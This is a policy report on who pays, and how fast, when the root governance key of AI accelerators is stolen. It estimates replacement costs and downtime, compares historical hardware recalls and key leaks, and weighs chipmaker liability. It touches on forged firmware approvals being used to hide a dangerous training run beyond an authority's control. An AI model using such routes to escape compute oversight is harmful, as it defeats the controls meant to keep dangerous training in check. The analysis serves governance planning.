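Making extra chips is hard because a processor is unusable without high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and both are scarce. Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of this memory, in stacks of chips that sit beside the processor inside the same package. In advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and memory by mounting them on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, does much of this work, and rival AI chips compete for the same kind of capacity.

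The reference fleet would need 144 million gigabytes of this memory. The old chips contain the same amount, but recovering it in working order from half a million sealed packages is probably impractical.

In August 2026, Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of its 2028 fiscal year, in January 2028. Its customers' forecasts implied that sales could double in fiscal 2028, but it could promise growth of only 70%, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Management blamed the AI boom for the memory shortage and said memory prices would rise further in 2027. In November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast to about 75%.

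More recent evidence suggests the shortage may be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. He also cites a June JPMorgan estimate that all chipmakers together would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. The reference fleet equals about 2% of the 2027 total.

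These reports contradict Nvidia's forecast less than they seem to, because rents can fall from a very high level while factories are still sold out, and most of the new supply is due in 2027. But the cost of a compromise would depend a good deal on when it happened. In a glut, owners could rent substitutes while they waited for replacements, and Nvidia might have spare racks.

### Who would wait longer?

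While supply is short, replacement racks have to come from other customers' orders. Reserving a quarter of output for 14 weeks would set those customers back by a total of about three and a half weeks of production. They would still receive more than they did a year earlier, because Nvidia's sales have doubled. One of them, Amazon's cloud business, agreed in 2026 to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, and the reference fleet equals half a year of those deliveries.

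Nvidia already has rules for deciding who gets chips. It checks whether a customer has the money and will have a building and power supply ready in the quarter of delivery. According to a report on the November earnings call, a customer without an investment-grade credit rating must also show that somebody has committed to pay for the computing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, says every customer pays the same price.

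Owners of compromised racks would do well on the first test because they have powered sites with empty floor space. Hyperscalers would also pass the other tests. A neocloud might not, because the order to replace its racks would also have cut off the income it needed to pay its debts. Under the existing rules, small owners could therefore wait longest for replacements unless someone guaranteed their payments. Companies with half-finished buildings would also lose their places in the queue to owners with working ones.

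The effect on rents would be small in the reference case, where the fleet is 1.26 million H100-equivalents, around 2% of the world's capacity at the end of 2026. Rents have recently changed by much more than this loss would move them. An index of B300 rents fell 24% between mid-October and late November, according to Parekh. But taking 4 million B300s out of service would remove about a sixth of world capacity, and rents would probably rise sharply.

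Spare chips could fill some of the gap. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX is offering to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. They would replace about 4% of the reference fleet's computing capacity.

### Could the Defense Production Act move replacements to the front?

Owners in the United States could probably get priority for replacement orders through the government. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods. A contract with a priority rating goes ahead of unrated ones, and the supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which could plausibly cover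 the largest AI data centres.

The Act would also help by limiting prices and liability. The system's rules forbid suppliers to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, so suppliers could not use a compulsory purchase to raise prices. The Act also shields companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply, so customers whose racks arrived late could not sue Nvidia for the delay.

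But it would change who gets the chips much more easily than how many are made. Nvidia is an American company and decides which customers receive its output, so a rated order could immediately change who is supplied first. The president has no such authority over TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory plants of SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. Of the three big suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, only Micron is American. The US government would have to ask the foreign companies for help, and they would have contracts with other customers to honour.

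Prioritising replacements for owners abroad would be harder. The definition of national defence covers some military and infrastructure assistance to foreign countries, but a government that put foreign data centres ahead of American customers could expect objections at home. If it served American owners first, the chips furthest from its inspectors would run on the compromised key the longest. Congress also has to renew the main priority powers periodically, so the government could use them only if they were in force when the key leaked.

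### What does a month offline cost?

A fleet of 500,000 chips that stops for 30 days loses 360 million GPU-hours. Multiplying those hours by an hourly rate is a common way to price the loss, but the result can vary fourfold depending on the rate.

The lowest sensible rate is the owner's cost, which Data Gravity calculated as $2.88 per used hour for racks rented out 80% of the time. A fifth of the 360 million hours would have been idle anyway, and multiplying the rest by $2.88 gives $830 million. About $650 million of that is depreciation, and the rest pays for space, power and cooling.

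Market rents are much higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85 per GPU-hour for the B300 on November 28, close to the $10.50 Data Gravity found listed for the older GB200 in August. At $10.85, the 360 million hours are worth $3.9 billion, or $3.1 billion if customers would have used 80% of them.

| Price of 30 days offline | Rate per used hour | All hours | 80% of hours |
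|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost | $2.88 | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Listed GB200 rent, August 2026 | $10.50 | $3.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| B300 rent, November 2026 | $10.85 | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion |

Rents vary by provider and contract. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists September prices for the B200, a slightly weaker chip, of $6.69 an hour from Lambda, $8.60 from CoreWeave and $14.24 from Amazon. Long contracts often cost less than these list prices.

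The owner's cost measures only what an owner spends on equipment that earns nothing. It could serve as a minimum payment, or as a rough measure of loss for a company that had spare capacity and lost no customers. A cloud company that loses paying customers has a claim based on the rent in its contracts, less the electricity it saves. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity savings for the whole fleet would be under $100 million a month.

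A tenant, such as an AI developer, that has to move elsewhere loses the difference between its old rent and its new rent, plus the cost of moving and the value of the work it couldn't do in the meantime. The market rent is the best starting point for estimating the public's loss, since customers would not have paid it unless the computing was worth at least that much to them. Adding the landlord's lost rent to the tenant's full replacement rent would count much of the same computing twice.

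Counting only the owners' month offline also leaves out a loss to other companies. In a shortage, the owners' replacement racks delay other customers' orders, and those customers go without the computing until supply catches up with demand.

### Three ways to schedule the replacement

An authority could shut down every compromised chip at once, replace the fleet in stages while the remaining chips keep running, or let owners wait until they would have upgraded anyway. The comparison below assumes that the reference fleet is two years old and that the fix needs only new key data. It also assumes that the first replacement racks arrive after 10 weeks, that 500 more arrive each week until the fourteenth week of deliveries, and that each rack takes four weeks to return to service.

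| | Shut down at once | Replace in stages | Wait for the normal upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hardware's unused value | $20 billion | $20 billion | little or none |
| Average time offline | 21 weeks | 4 weeks | only the usual changeover |
| Lost computing, at market rent | $15 billion | $3 billion | little or none |
| Lost computing, at owner's cost | $4 billion | $0.8 billion | little or none |
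| Time running on the compromised key | none, if owners obey | 10 to 24 weeks | about 3 years |

The hardware loss is the same under the first two schedules because owners pay the same $39 billion for new racks and receive them on the same dates. This loss is less than the old racks' $24 billion book value on the day of the compromise because those racks are about five months older when the average replacement enters service. A scheme that paid owners the full $24 billion plus rent for the wait would compensate them twice for part of those five months.

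The first two schedules differ only in whether the old chips run while their owners wait for replacements. Keeping the whole fleet off costs about $730 million a week at market rent, or about $190 million at the owner's cost. The authority has to judge whether a week of exposure would be worse than that. It might well be if the thief were using the key to hide a dangerous training run. But if the authority only suspected a theft, and inspectors could watch the large sites for a few months, $12 billion would be a lot to pay to reduce exposure by an average of 17 weeks.

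Immediate shutdown would also be hard to enforce, because the authority has just lost the mechanism that might have enforced it. Someone would have to check that the racks were off, and owners facing five months without income would have a strong reason to keep some on. If the fix needed a new circuit pattern, the average wait would be about 42 weeks, and immediate shutdown would lose $31 billion worth of computing. Staged replacement would still cost $3 billion in lost computing, but the last chips would run on the compromised key for about 45 weeks.

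If the fleet is replaced in stages, starting with the largest clusters quickly removes the compromised chips most able to train an advanced model, though it doesn't reduce the total number of weeks that compromised chips spend running. It also suits the supply chain, because large owners have skilled staff and can take hundreds of racks at one site. About 2,000 racks, or 29% of the fleet, would be offline at any one time.

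The objection to replacing the largest clusters first is that they are also the easiest to watch. They draw as much power as a town, employ many people and mostly belong to well-known companies. Smaller groups of chips, especially those with unknown owners or in countries that smugglers use, may be more likely to run on forged approvals. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense if the main fear is a secret attempt to train a frontier model. If an authority mainly fears smuggling, it should start with the chips it can monitor least, even though that would be slower and cover less computing each week.

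Waiting for the normal upgrade is cheapest because owners would be buying new machines anyway. But it might leave chips exposed for much longer than three years, because owners keep old chips for as long as the chips earn money, whatever their book value. The four-year-old H100 still rented for $2.95 an hour in November 2026, and Laurent cites a survey that put used ones at $15,000 to $28,000. An owner who upgraded would probably sell or relet the old chips, with the compromised key still in them. The authority would need a deadline for retiring them and proof that nobody had put them back into service elsewhere.

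The schedules can be combined. If half the fleet sat in a few very large clusters, replacing only those clusters during the first seven weeks of deliveries would halve the early cost, to about $10 billion in hardware value and $1.5 billion in lost computing. The other 250,000 chips could stay in service under closer inspection until their upgrade dates, or leave sooner if the authority paid their owners to surrender them. Until they left service, they would amount to more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a very large training run if someone managed to gather them in one place.

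## What did earlier forced replacements of hardware cost, and who paid?

Companies and governments have replaced other kinds of hardware after thieves stole a secret, a product failed or a government stopped trusting a supplier. The closest precedent in purpose is the American programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from telephone networks. Its approved cost was $4.98 billion, about 2.7 times the first estimate. Six years after Congress passed the law, carriers had finished fewer than half of the projects. The most similar case in technology is a 2023 leak of keys whose public halves were fixed in personal computers, after which nobody replaced the hardware.

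### RSA's login tokens

A SecurID token is a small device that displays a new numerical code about once a minute. It calculates the code from the time and a secret number stored inside it, and the employer's login server does the same calculation with its own copy of the secret. In March 2011, RSA, which made the tokens, disclosed that hackers had extracted information about SecurID from its systems. Schneier pointed out at the time, in *RSA Security, Inc Hacked*, that the tokens could not be upgraded, so a real compromise would mean replacing them.

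RSA later told Congress that it had discovered the attack while it was still going on, but it took almost three months to offer new tokens widely. It initially said that the stolen information would not allow a successful direct attack on its customers. It changed its position after hackers attacked Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer that used SecurID. iTnews' *RSA offers to replace broken tokens* put the number of tokens that might need replacing at up to 40 million.

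After the breach, RSA offered replacement SecurID tokens to customers with concentrated groups of users, who mostly used them to protect company networks and intellectual property, according to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks*. For banks and others with large, scattered groups of consumers, it offered help with monitoring that would flag suspicious logins. iTnews' *RSA token replacement highest downunder after breach* reported that about 10% of customers worldwide eventually replaced their tokens.

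RSA's parent company, EMC, paid, taking a special charge of $66.3 million in the second quarter of 2011, or $56.2 million after tax (EMC, 2011). According to Computerworld Australia, EMC had already recorded some costs in the first quarter, and by the end of June it held a reserve of $81.3 million, which it expected to cover the work through the end of the year. Its 2012 forecast included an $18 million gain from releasing the part of the reserve it no longer needed, according to StorageNewsletter's *EMC*.

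The reserve comes to about $2 for each of the 40 million tokens, but the cost per token replaced must have been higher. It would have been about $20 if the 10% of customers had held 10% of the tokens, but customers varied a lot in size and the true number isn't public. EMC could easily afford either amount. According to its annual report, RSA's gross margin fell from 69.6% to 56.8% in 2011, while its revenue rose by 13.5% to $828 million. EMC also attributed the wider offer to customers' worries after press coverage of the attacks. Customers who relied on the tokens for protection wanted sound ones, and RSA wanted to keep those customers.

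### Pay-television cards

Satellite television companies have faced the same problem many times. A smart card in the subscriber's receiver holds the secrets that unlock the channels. Once pirates learn to copy a card, the operator can send new cards to its subscribers and change the broadcast so the old cards stop working. DirecTV, an American operator, replaced its cards several times between the mid-1990s and 2004.

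Pay-TV operators could replace compromised cards and keep the receivers because they had put the secrets in a cheap, removable part. Assuming a new card costs $10 including postage, an operator with 10 million subscribers would pay $100 million. The operator normally pays first and can recover some of the money through subscriptions or from its card supplier.

Recovering the cost of a card swap from another company is hard. EchoStar, which ran the Dish Network, sued NDS, which made cards for rival operators, alleging that it had helped pirates break Dish's cards. In 2008 a federal jury in California rejected most of the case. It awarded EchoStar $45.69 in actual damages and $1,000 in statutory damages, far less than a card swap costs.

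### Estonia's identity cards

Estonia avoided most of the cost of replacement because its cards could accept new keys over the internet. Each Estonian identity card has a chip with its own private keys, which the holder uses to sign documents and log in to public services. In 2017 Czech researchers found that chips from the German company Infineon generated these keys in a flawed way, so anyone with a card's public key and a lot of computing power could calculate the private key. Postimees' *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* put this calculation at 140 processor-years or less, which a large data centre could finish in days.

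The flaw affected about 800,000 Estonian cards and at least a billion chips worldwide. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), a review by the country's Information System Authority (RIA), credits two design choices for the quick recovery. Cardholders could already update their cards from a home computer with a card reader, and the firmware contained several cryptographic libraries, so the cards could switch to a different method of making keys. The flaw also left intact the separate keys that controlled card management. In effect, this was a leak of lower-level keys, which is cheap to repair because an intact higher-level key can authorise the repair.

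The authorities released the update on October 25, 2017 and suspended 760,000 certificates on November 3. Cards that had not been updated no longer worked online but remained valid as ordinary identity documents. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that 327,000 cards, or 41% of those affected, had been updated a month later. Of the first 232,000 or so updates, about 188,000 were done remotely, according to Postimees' *State files claim against ID-card manufacturer*. The remaining owners had until the end of March 2018 to update, after which the state permanently revoked the old certificates.

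Postimees reported that the direct cost was at least €4 million and that staff time cost at least as much again. Together, that is about €10 per affected card. The state paid first and then tried to recover the money from Gemalto, which had supplied the cards containing Infineon's chips.

The dispute depended on who had known about the flaw and when. Infineon learned of it on February 1, 2017 but did not tell Gemalto until June 14. Postimees obtained letters showing that Gemalto told Estonian officials the next day, and that Austria had already shut down similar cards. Officials did little until the researchers contacted them directly on August 30, which weakened the state's initial €20 million claim. By the following year the two sides were discussing a payment of about €1.5 million, which they described as half of the direct costs.

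Gemalto eventually paid €2.2 million. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* describes this as a 2021 order to pay compensation, though other accounts call it a settlement. Even if the whole payment related to the Infineon flaw, the state was left with almost three-quarters of an €8 million bill. A separate claim, for €152 million, concerned a different fault. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* explains that Gemalto had generated the private keys of more than 74,000 cards outside the chip, in breach of the security requirements. Gemalto denied breaking the contract.

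### The MSI leak

The 2023 leak from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, is the best available evidence of what happens when someone steals a signing key that can't be revoked in the hardware. The leak involved Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot for personal computers. The computer maker generates the signing key and permanently stores a fingerprint of the public half in fuses in the machine. An accelerator with its root public key in fuses would work in much the same way.

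In spring 2023 an extortion gang broke into MSI and published stolen files. Binarly, a firmware-security company, found that the files included Boot Guard private keys for 116 MSI products and firmware-update signing keys for 57. Anyone with the Boot Guard keys could sign malicious start-up code that the affected machines would accept. MSI could not make machines it had already sold reject the leaked Boot Guard keys, because the fuses that determine which key a machine trusts cannot be changed.

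MSI did not recall the affected hardware. It told customers to download firmware only from its official website. Nobody paid for replacements, and the owners kept the remaining risk.

That was a reasonable choice for most owners. An attacker still had to get the malicious firmware onto a particular machine and past other defences. More importantly, the security feature protected the owners, who had no wish to install forged firmware. A governance key is meant to restrain the owner, who may welcome forged firmware, so the MSI case doesn't show that an authority could safely leave compromised accelerators in service. But it shows that a leak won't automatically lead to replacement, even when the key can't be changed, because someone has to demand it and most of MSI's customers had no reason to.

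### Recalls of faulty products

Intel's Pentium recall is the best-known replacement of computer chips. The processor's division table was missing some entries, so a few calculations gave slightly wrong answers. After a mathematician publicised the flaw in autumn 1994, Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. The policy caused a public outcry, and IBM stopped shipping computers with the flawed chip. On December 20 Intel agreed to replace any flawed chip on request.

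Intel charged $475 million against its 1994 earnings, including the value of flawed chips still in stock. The charge was about 4% of its revenue that year, or about $95 for each of the roughly 5 million flawed chips. Only a small fraction of individual owners asked for a replacement, because most would never have noticed the error.

Nvidia has itself covered the cost of laptop graphics chips that failed because of weak materials in the chip package. In July 2008 it told investors it expected a charge of $150 million to $200 million for repairs, returns and replacements. More chips failed than it had assumed, and by January 2011 the total had reached about $476 million net of insurance payments, 2.4 times the top of the first range. Nvidia never published the number of affected chips, which is needed to calculate a cost per unit.

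Laptop owners also sued, and the settlement led to an argument about what counted as an equal replacement. Some HP owners objected that the basic Compaq laptop they were offered was worse than the one they had to give up. An accelerator owner could raise the same objection to a newer rack that had a better peak rating but ran the owner's software less well.

The Takata airbag recall was far larger, eventually covering about 67 million inflators in the United States and 100 million worldwide. The Japanese company's inflators used a propellant that could degrade in heat and humidity and then explode with too much force, throwing metal into the car. The first recall, in 2008, covered about 4,000 Hondas, and the total grew as regulators and carmakers found more dangerous inflators.

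Takata could not pay for the inflator replacements. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud and to provide $850 million for carmakers, along with a fine and a fund for victims. It filed for bankruptcy in June. Tokyo Shoko Research, a Japanese credit-research firm, estimated Takata's liabilities at 1.7 trillion yen, or $15 billion, including recall costs that carmakers had already paid. That is about $150 per inflator, though the total included other debts. The carmakers had to continue the repairs and recovered only a small part of their money.

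Several million American cars still had the old airbag inflators more than a decade after the first recall, even though the repairs were free and the fault could be fatal. Owners of older cars were the hardest to reach because the cars had changed hands, often more than once. Owners of resold or smuggled accelerators would be hard to reach for the same reason.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

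The American government acted against Huawei and ZTE for a different reason, the fear that China could use their equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks. The equipment generally worked well, and many small rural carriers had bought it because it was cheap. A law signed in March 2020 set up a programme, commonly called "rip and replace", to reimburse carriers for removing it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, runs the programme.

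In September 2020 the FCC announced that the carriers initially expected to spend $1.84 billion, of which about $1.62 billion appeared to qualify for reimbursement. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion that December, which appeared to be enough to cover the full cost. But when carriers submitted detailed applications in early 2022, they asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved $4.98 billion as reasonable.

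Part of the increase came from Congress raising the eligibility limit from 2 million customers per carrier to 10 million. That cannot explain most of it, because carriers within the old limit alone needed far more than $1.9 billion. The FCC gave those carriers priority and could still offer only 39.5% of their approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace*. The first figures were guesses made before carriers had designed their new networks or obtained firm quotes.

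The $3.08 billion shortfall lasted until December 2024, when Congress let the FCC borrow the money from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed it in March 2025 and raised the smaller carriers' allocations to 100% of their approved costs. Level 3, a larger company whose applications the FCC had denied for lack of funds, got the remainder, 29.79% of its cost estimates.

Once the program was fully funded, the smaller carriers had one year to finish the work, with a deadline of May 8, 2026. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), published that June, found that they had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%. Most of the others obtained extensions. In September, Neenan (2026) reported in *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* that the FCC had recently granted extensions to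 participants.

By then the main obstacle had shifted from money to supply. About 35% of the carriers in the latest round of updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. They described long waits, higher prices and competition from other buyers. Fewer blamed worker shortages, bad weather or slow permits, including permits to work on federal land.

The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May 2026, 30% of the approved cost of $4.98 billion. Carriers submit invoices as they go, so payments lag behind the work, and the final cost could still differ from the approved amount. The average cost across the 126 applications is at most about $40 million. Each application covers a carrier's whole affected network, so this average doesn't give a useful cost per device.

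An auction of radio spectrum in June 2026 raised about $3.5 billion (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out*), and by September the FCC had used the proceeds to repay its $3.08 billion loan from the Treasury. Wireless companies supplied the cash and received spectrum licences in return. The public ultimately paid, because the auction proceeds would normally have gone to the Treasury. Huawei and ZTE contributed nothing, while carriers bore the costs of several years of uncertainty and any expenses that the FCC refused to reimburse.

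### The cases compared

| Case | Units affected | Cost | Time taken | Share replaced or repaired | Who paid first, and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA tokens, 2011 | Up to 40 million | $81 million reserved; about $2 per affected token | About 9 months | About 10% of customers | EMC throughout |
| Pay-television cards | Millions per operator | Perhaps $10 each | Varied | Nearly all cards in paid use | Operators; partly subscribers or suppliers |
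| Estonian cards, 2017 | 800,000 | At least €8 million; about €10 each | 5 months | 41% in the first month | The state; Gemalto repaid €2.2 million |
| MSI keys, 2023 | 116 products | No replacement cost | None | None | Owners kept the risk |
| Intel Pentium, 1994 | About 5 million | $475 million; about $95 each | No fixed end | A small fraction of individual owners | Intel throughout |
| Nvidia laptop chips, 2008 | Not published | $476 million | Charges over 2½ years | Not published | Nvidia; partly its insurers |
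| Takata airbags, from 2008 | About 100 million | About $15 billion; about $150 each | More than 10 years | Most, but not all, in the US | Takata and carmakers; mainly carmakers |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment, from 2020 | 126 applications from smaller carriers | $4.98 billion approved; up to $40 million per application | More than 6 years | 42% of applications by June 2026 | Carriers and the Treasury; the public |

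The costs per unit are simple averages over all the affected hardware, except where noted in the table. They understate the cost of each replacement in the RSA and Intel cases, because most owners kept their existing hardware.

### How far off could an estimate for accelerators be?

Early estimates were too low when nobody knew how much hardware would need work. Nvidia had to guess how many chips would fail, Takata's recall kept spreading to new models, and the American carriers hadn't planned their new networks. By contrast, EMC set aside money for more replacements than its customers eventually wanted.

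The cost of replacing accelerators should be easier to estimate. The chipmaker knows which chips contain the compromised public key, all of them need replacing, and racks have a market price, even if buyers pay different amounts. Most of the $39 billion reference case is for standard racks, so a 2.7-fold increase like the Huawei programme's, which would bring the total to $105 billion, is unlikely without a jump in Nvidia's prices. Delivery, installation and connection, which make up about $4.7 billion of the total, are less certain. If those costs alone rose 2.7-fold, the bill would grow by $8 billion, to about $47 billion.

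The bigger danger is a mistake about which chips are affected. If investigators found after a few months that the thief had also taken the keys for a second batch, the number of chips to replace could double. Takata's recall also grew when regulators discovered that more kinds of inflator were dangerous. An early budget should therefore allow for more chips as well as higher prices.

### Money can take longer than manufacturing

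A 24-week replacement of the reference fleet assumes that owners can place orders almost at once. The Huawei programme took five years to go from a law to full funding, and five years could be an accelerator's entire accounting life. If a government took that long to find the money, the compromised chips would run throughout, and it would be paying to replace them just as owners were ready to retire them anyway.

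The physical work should go faster in data centres than in rural telephone networks. Carriers had to send crews to scattered towers, sometimes in bad weather and on land where they needed a permit. The reference fleet's 6,944 racks could fit in a few dozen buildings with staff on site. The two cases are more alike in supply, because even fully funded carriers had to compete for equipment. A sudden order for half a million accelerators would meet a much tighter market.

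Reluctance to admit the problem also caused delays. RSA's customers waited almost three months for a general offer of replacements, and Estonian officials lost about two and a half months after Gemalto's first warning. A chipmaker that suspected the theft of a root key would have even more reason to hesitate, because announcing it could cost tens of billions of dollars.

### When did suppliers pay?

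Intel, Nvidia and EMC paid most of the direct costs of their own failures. They could afford to, and each wanted to keep selling to the same customers. EMC's special charge was only 0.3% of its annual revenue. Replacing the reference fleet would be a heavier burden for Nvidia, but not an impossible one. It would cost $39 billion, or 9% of the roughly $430 billion a year that Nvidia's data-centre business brings in at the rate of the quarter to October 2026. Replacing 4 million chips would cost $316 billion, almost three-quarters of that annual revenue.

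Takata's liabilities were more than twice its annual sales, so the carmakers it supplied had to pay regardless of who was legally at fault. A small maker of AI chips could end up in the same position. In Estonia, the supplier, Gemalto, was solvent, but both sides had been slow to act and the state had trouble proving that Gemalto was to blame. In the Huawei programme, the government objected to who had made the equipment, and an ordinary product claim would not have made Huawei pay for a political decision. The theft of a governance key could lead to a dispute like either of these, especially if a government had demanded the mechanism and nobody could establish where the thief got the key. The chipmaker's legal duties would then matter a good deal in deciding who pays.

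### Why tokens and recalls are weak guides

An installed GB300-class accelerator costs about $79,000, roughly 4,000 times as much as a $20 token. A supplier can send a token to anyone who asks and absorb the loss from invalid claims. Because accelerators cost so much more, it has to check that each claimant owns a compromised chip before replacing one, and decide how much of the new chip's value the owner should pay for.

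A compromised accelerator also keeps its value, unlike an old login token or television card. A token is useless once the login server stops accepting its secret, and a card is useless once the operator changes the signal, so nobody needs to collect them. An accelerator can still train a model or earn rent, so whoever runs the replacement scheme has to take it away or destroy it. If the owner keeps it and also receives a new one, the scheme has paid to increase the amount of uncontrolled computing.

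A product recall normally benefits the owner, who gets a safe airbag or a working laptop. An accelerator's owner would give up a chip that still computes correctly, lose weeks of income and get back one that an outside authority can control again. Many Pentium owners didn't bother to replace a chip with a flaw in its arithmetic, and accelerator owners would have less reason to volunteer unless they were paid well or penalised for refusing.

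The Huawei programme is a better guide because carriers also had to give up working equipment for a public purpose. But the FCC has powers over carriers that few authorities have over chip owners. It can demand repayment from carriers that break the rules and bar them from other federal subsidies. Even so, it has had trouble confirming what happened to the old equipment. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications, a New York company, for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. A Utah provider agreed to pay $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. Penalties of that size would not deter an owner from keeping a GB300 rack, whose 72 working chips could earn more than $11,000 a day at November 2026 rents.

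## Should the chipmaker pay?

A chipmaker that both designed the key system and guarded the root key should pay much of the replacement cost, because nobody else could have prevented the theft as cheaply. Current law would rarely require it to. American courts mostly leave such losses to the sale contract, Nvidia's published terms exclude many of them, and the EU's new rules either start too late or don't cover business owners. Nvidia could replace the reference fleet with a few months' profit. Replacing 4 million chips would strain it much more, and a smaller maker might not survive paying to replace a much smaller fleet.

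### What the maker controls and earns

The chipmaker decides how many chips share a root key, whether the chips carry a spare key, and how many people must approve each signature. It normally guards the root key too. An owner who buys a finished rack can't inspect or improve these arrangements.

The maker also earns a lot from each chip. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so its products cost about a quarter of its revenue to make. Replacement racks for the reference fleet would cost $35 billion, of which Nvidia's own parts account for about $32 billion. At that margin, Nvidia could make those parts for about $8 billion. If it sold them at the normal price, it would earn a gross profit of about $24 billion from replacing hardware compromised by the failure of its own key.

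Nvidia would gain that much only if it had spare capacity. While it is sold out, replacement racks take the place of other sales.

| Effect on Nvidia's profit before tax | Sells at market price | Sells at production cost | Gives them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has spare capacity | gains $24 billion | no change | loses $8 billion |
| Nvidia is sold out | no change | loses $24 billion | loses $32 billion |

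The sold-out figures assume that customers who lose their place in the queue buy from a rival. If they wait instead, Nvidia is paid later and loses less. The production cost is also approximate because the margin is an average across everything Nvidia sells. Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which would raise the cost to about $9 billion.

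The price Nvidia charges for its parts affects how much everyone else has to pay. Replacing the reference fleet costs $39 billion at market prices. The total would be about $15.5 billion if Nvidia supplied its parts at production cost and owners paid the usual price for other parts and installation.

### Who could have prevented the theft most cheaply?

Many lawyers and economists argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the least cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A company that will pay for a theft has a reason to spend on preventing it until further precautions would cost more than they save. It has much less reason to do so if someone else will pay.

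A precaution is worth taking if

*B* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *B* is its yearly cost, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of an irreparable theft without and with the precaution, and *L* is the loss. For the reference fleet, *L* is about $23 billion if the authority replaces it in stages, counting the old racks' unused value and the lost computing. Suppose a spare key in a second vault cut the yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would then be worth up to $23 million a year. The true chances are unknown, but a maker that bore none of the loss would weigh the cost of the vault only against the damage to its reputation and sales.

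Owners can't do much to prevent the theft of a chipmaker's root key, but they can reduce their losses. For example, a cloud company that buys from two chipmakers will have fewer racks offline if one maker's key is stolen. If the maker paid for every hour of lost computing, owners would have less reason to prepare. This is a reason to make the chipmaker pay for the replacement hardware and have owners bear part of the cost of lost computing.

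The answer changes if the chipmaker didn't hold the key. Suppose a government demanded a licensing system, generated the key and kept the only copy. If the key were then stolen, charging the maker would not improve the government's security. But the maker might still bear some responsibility for the design. If it was free to include a spare key and didn't, the theft requires new hardware when an update could have been enough. The maker could reasonably pay part of that extra cost, even if the government was responsible for the leak.

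A specialist contractor might guard the key instead. The contractor would be best placed to prevent a theft, but it might have only a few million dollars in assets. Whoever hired it could have inspected its work and required it to carry insurance, and so should be liable to the owners and then recover what it can from the contractor.

Liability is harder to assign when control is shared. Suppose three organisations must all sign before a chip accepts an order, and each has a 1% chance of losing its key in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three lose their keys in the same year is one in a million. But each organisation may rely on the other two to be careful, and one that would pay only a third of the loss gets only a third of the financial benefit of its own precautions. Making each liable for the whole loss would restore the incentive to take precautions,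 but owners would then pursue the richest, probably the chipmaker, even if its security had been no worse than the others'.

Investigators might also never find out how the thief obtained each key, and a dispute over fault could outlast the chips' useful life. The organisations should therefore agree on their shares of the cost in advance, perhaps with a larger share for any that had failed a security audit.

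### Reasons to spare the maker, and how to limit its liability

A chip runs just as fast after its root key is stolen. The owner loses the use of it only because an authority orders it out of service. The chipmaker could therefore argue, with some justification, that it delivered the computing power it promised.

This defence is weaker against customers who also bought the chip for its security. In its results for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) said that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, uses the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's GPUs. Those features are meant to keep data private even from the machine's operator. A customer can't rely on them if a thief can approve the chip's firmware. A company that trains its own models in its own building has lost less.

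The maker has a better excuse if the law required the governance feature, though this depends on how much of the design the law prescribed. The March text of the Chip Security Act left the design open, so a maker that responded with a single unchangeable key would have chosen the design most expensive to repair. If officials had specified that key system, the maker could fairly blame them.

Making the chipmaker pay for everything would also let the authority order a replacement at no cost to itself. An official who didn't have to raise $39 billion might order one on a weak suspicion, even if a few months of inspections would have been enough.

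Where governance features are voluntary, the threat of unlimited liability could lead chipmakers to leave them out to avoid the risk of a $316 billion bill for 4 million chips. It would also give makers that had already added the features another reason to keep quiet about a suspected theft. Making the features mandatory would solve only the first problem, and makers would probably pass some of the expected cost on to buyers.

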